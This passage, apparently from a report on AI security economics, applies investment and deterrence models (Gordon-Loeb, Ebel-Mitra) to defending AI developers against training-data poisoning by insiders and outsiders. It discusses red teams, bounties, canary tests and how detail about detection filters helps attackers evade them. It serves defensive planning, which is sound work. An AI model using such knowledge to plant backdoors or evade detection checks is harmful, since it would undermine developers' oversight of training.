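The cheapest control that deters attackers may have little to do with machine learning. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies don't need models trained to resist attacks. Such training reduces accuracy, as described earlier, and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as standard training.

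To defend against poisoning, Raff and colleagues point to cryptographic signing, which lets a developer check that nobody has changed a dataset since its supplier signed it. Like a checksum, a signature doesn't reveal poison that was in the data before it was signed.

### The 37% rule

The best-known answer to how much a company should spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In their model, an attack on a company's information succeeds with probability v if the company adds no further protection. Spending z lowers this probability to S(z, v), which they call the security breach probability function. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The net benefit of spending z is

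[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. They worked through two families of functions with this property. One is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how productive the spending is. When β is 1, the best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. In one of their examples, L is $400,000, v is 1 and α is 0.00001, so the company should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss. If v were below 0.25, it should spend nothing.

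They proved that for both families the best amount is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, and it is often much lower. In the other family, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1), very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that spending is worthwhile only in a middle range of v, from about 0.1 to 0.7 with the same L and α. If anyone can edit a dataset, the developer might do better to stop using it than to protect it.

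The result also depends on the assumptions that the company cares only about average losses, new security has no fixed costs, and no loss is catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb say that the model isn't intended for national assets, so it wouldn't cover a backdoor in military software. They also hold the probability of an attack fixed, so the company in the model can make attacks fail but can't deter anyone.

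Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit applied to every breach function that met their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't by finding functions that met all the conditions and justified spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a smoothness requirement, the figure came close to 100%. He credits Hausken with the first counterexamples, but these changed the original conditions considerably.

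For example, suppose a company expects to lose $100,000 and can remove the risk completely for $95,000, with each dollar removing an equal share of the risk. If the first dollar is worth spending, so are the rest, and the company should spend 95% of its expected loss.

Later researchers proved that the 37% limit does hold if each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Deterrence breaks this condition. In the insider example, the last five points of detection removed all the remaining risk at once, so the developer could reasonably spend much more than 37% of her expected loss to reach the threshold.

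*Productivity Space of Information Security in an Extension of the Gordon-Loeb's Investment Model* (Matsuura, 2009) includes deterrence by letting spending reduce the probability of an attack as well as its chance of success. When spending deters attacks effectively, even highly vulnerable information can be worth protecting. But the paper describes deterrence with a formula and doesn't model the attacker's decision.

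### When the attacker can spend more too

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, give the attacker a decision of his own. They adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender invests first, and the attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability s, and success is worth B, the attacker stops altogether when

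s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/B)

When c is small compared with B, this is roughly c/B, the point at which an attempt costs as much as it earns on average. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "Price of Deterrence".

In one of their examples, a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt costs 1. The table gives results calculated from their formulas. The number of attempts measures effort, so it doesn't have to be a whole number.

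| Defender's spending | Chance each attempt works | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.8 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

The defender does best by spending 6.88, about three-quarters of what she would lose on average if she did nothing. If she expected exactly one attack and used Gordon and Loeb's formula, she would spend only 1.74. She would then expect a 27% chance of a breach, but the attacker responds by nearly doubling his attempts, so the chance is actually 69%.

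Sometimes deterrence costs too much. In another example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the attacker, who spends $3,500 per attempt. If each attempt initially has a 60% chance of success, deterring the attacker costs about $88,000, which is less than the expected loss of about $94,500, so the defender should pay for it. If the chance is 70%, deterrence would cost about $103,000, and the defender should spend nothing. A small difference in initial vulnerability can therefore change the best decision from full deterrence to no spending. For some highly vulnerable systems, the best choice is to spend a moderate amount and accept that attacks will continue.

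These results apply best to attackers who can easily try again. A poisoner who has to wait for the next training run can't easily double his attempts, though he may be able to plant more documents. Ebel and Mitra also assume that the attacker knows his chance of success, that neither side has large fixed costs, and that failed attempts carry no penalty.

A penalty would make deterrence much cheaper. Without detection or a sanction, the developer would have to reduce the insider's success probability to about 0.1%, as calculated earlier. If she detects 20% of attacks and he faces the $500,000 sanction, she only needs to reduce it to 12.6%.

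### Pushing the attacker towards someone else

Suppose the insider could get a job at either of two developers, each of which detects 20% of attacks. A successful attack on either would cause $2 million of harm, so the expected harm is $800,000. One developer spends $100,000 to raise its detection probability to 0.4. The insider takes a job at the other, where attacking is worth $299,000 to him, compared with $99,000 at the better-defended one. The spending protects the developer that paid for it, but the expected harm to society is still $800,000.

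If both developers raise detection to 0.4, the attacker still attacks one of them, and the expected harm falls to $600,000. Together they have spent $200,000 to prevent $200,000 of harm. If both raise it to 0.5, he attacks neither, and they prevent the full $800,000 of harm. A common standard is therefore much more useful if it is high enough to make attacking any developer unprofitable.

Poisoned web pages spread differently, because several developers may collect the same page. If one developer filters it out, the others are no more likely to collect it. But if that developer reports the page, the others can delete it too, and the attacker may lose several targets at once. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats. They also recommend voluntary security standards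 from NIST, the US standards agency.

Companies may hesitate to report attacks because they bear the embarrassment while their competitors get much of the benefit. A reporting scheme could reduce this problem by keeping the victim's name confidential. If defenders rely on standards, companies may do only what is required.

Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, simulated a planned Japanese scheme that will rate companies' security from three to five stars in a public register. Companies can declare three stars themselves if a security expert confirms the rating, but four or five stars require outside certification. They found that large subsidies for the three-star level could weaken the incentive to reach four in their simulations. They call this a "checkbox compliance trap". Developers who all follow the same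 checklist may also overlook the same weaknesses.

In the model, a high rating also leads attackers to drop a company from their list of targets. Kanai and Matsuura assume this effect and don't measure it. They count it as a benefit to the company without considering whom the attacker targets next, so the benefit to society could be smaller.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

A developer needs estimates of c, s and d to apply the decision rule. She can hire a red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission) to try to poison a test version of a model. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the government organise such exercises on leading models and that private machine-learning security companies carry out the poisoning.

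A successful red team shows that an attack can cost as little as the team spent. A cheaper attack may still be possible, and a failure may only mean that the team lacked time or skill. The estimates will also be rough. If a team makes ten attempts at $5,000 each and succeeds twice, the average cost per success is $25,000. But the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%, which would put the true average cost between about $9,000 and $200,000.

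Like the testers in the decoy experiment, a red team faces no sanctions, so its results can't show whether the risk of sanctions would deter a real attacker. Real attackers may also have to pay for things the team gets free, such as access to the developer's systems, or may save money by using stolen accounts.

The developer could instead offer a bounty to anyone who can poison a test model, and raise it until somebody succeeds. The final bounty would be a rough market price for the attack, including the participant's time and the risk of earning nothing. A criminal would want more because of the risk of punishment, while a state or an activist might attack at a loss. If nobody claims the bounty, the attack may be expensive, or few skilled people may have heard of the offer.

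A bounty can also deter some attackers by giving them a better alternative. A $50,000 bounty would deter an attacker who expects to make $20,000, but not the insider who expects to make $299,000. The developer must limit the bounty to test data, or participants might poison her real data to win it.

The canary tests described earlier, in which staff plant known poison, give the most direct estimate of d. Staff should count how many whole test attacks the usual checks uncover, rather than how many poisoned documents.

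The defender may need fewer tests than she expects, because she only has to know whether her detection probability d is above the insider's threshold. If d were 0.5, she would catch five test attacks in a row only about 3% of the time, so five catches out of five are fairly good evidence that she is above the threshold. To show with similar confidence that she catches 99% of attacks, she would need to catch about 300 in a row.

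But the tests cover only the kinds of poison that her staff thought of, and a real attacker will look for others. He also bases his decision on what he believes d to be. None of these methods measures that belief or how much he values success.

### What to announce and what to hide

Better checks deter the insider only if he knows about them, but telling him too much can undo the benefit. Suppose the developer raises the detection probability to 0.5 and explains how the new checks work. If the insider uses the explanation to lower the detection probability to 0.3, the attack is worth $199,000 to him and he goes ahead.

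The defender should therefore treat her other controls like inspections, where the earlier advice was to publish how often they happen but hide what staff look for. She should announce what happens to people she catches, but withhold the filter's thresholds and the test samples. This fits the earlier finding that rational defenders hide information, because that finding was mostly about how the defences are designed. An outside auditor can check the details in confidence and confirm publicly that the controls exist. The Japanese ratings would work similarly at the four- and five-star levels.

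This advice fails in several cases:

- **The attacker already knows the details.** An employee may be able to read the filter's code, and an outsider may steal a colleague's password and do the same. The developer then needs controls that work even when he understands them, such as a second person's approval and logs that he can't alter.
- **The attacker overestimates the risk.** If the insider thinks the detection probability is 0.6 and learns that it is 0.2, the announcement makes him attack. Honest publicity deters only people who would otherwise underestimate the risk, so the developer should improve weak checks before publishing how often they work.
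- **The attacker wants attention or disruption.** An activist may take an announcement about expensive new filters as proof that his campaign is working.
- **The attacker can easily go elsewhere.** An announcement may simply send him to a developer that has said nothing. If some developers run effective checks without revealing which of them do, he has to allow for that risk at every target. Hidden checks can then protect developers who have none, as long as attackers know that some developers have them. An industry body could announce the checks without naming the companies that use them.

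Bluffing is also possible. Ebel and Mitra mention that each side might spread false estimates of the gains and losses at stake, but they don't analyse this possibility. A developer who exaggerates her checks could deter some attackers for a while. But an insider would probably find out, and after one well-publicised successful attack, outsiders might stop believing her accurate claims too.
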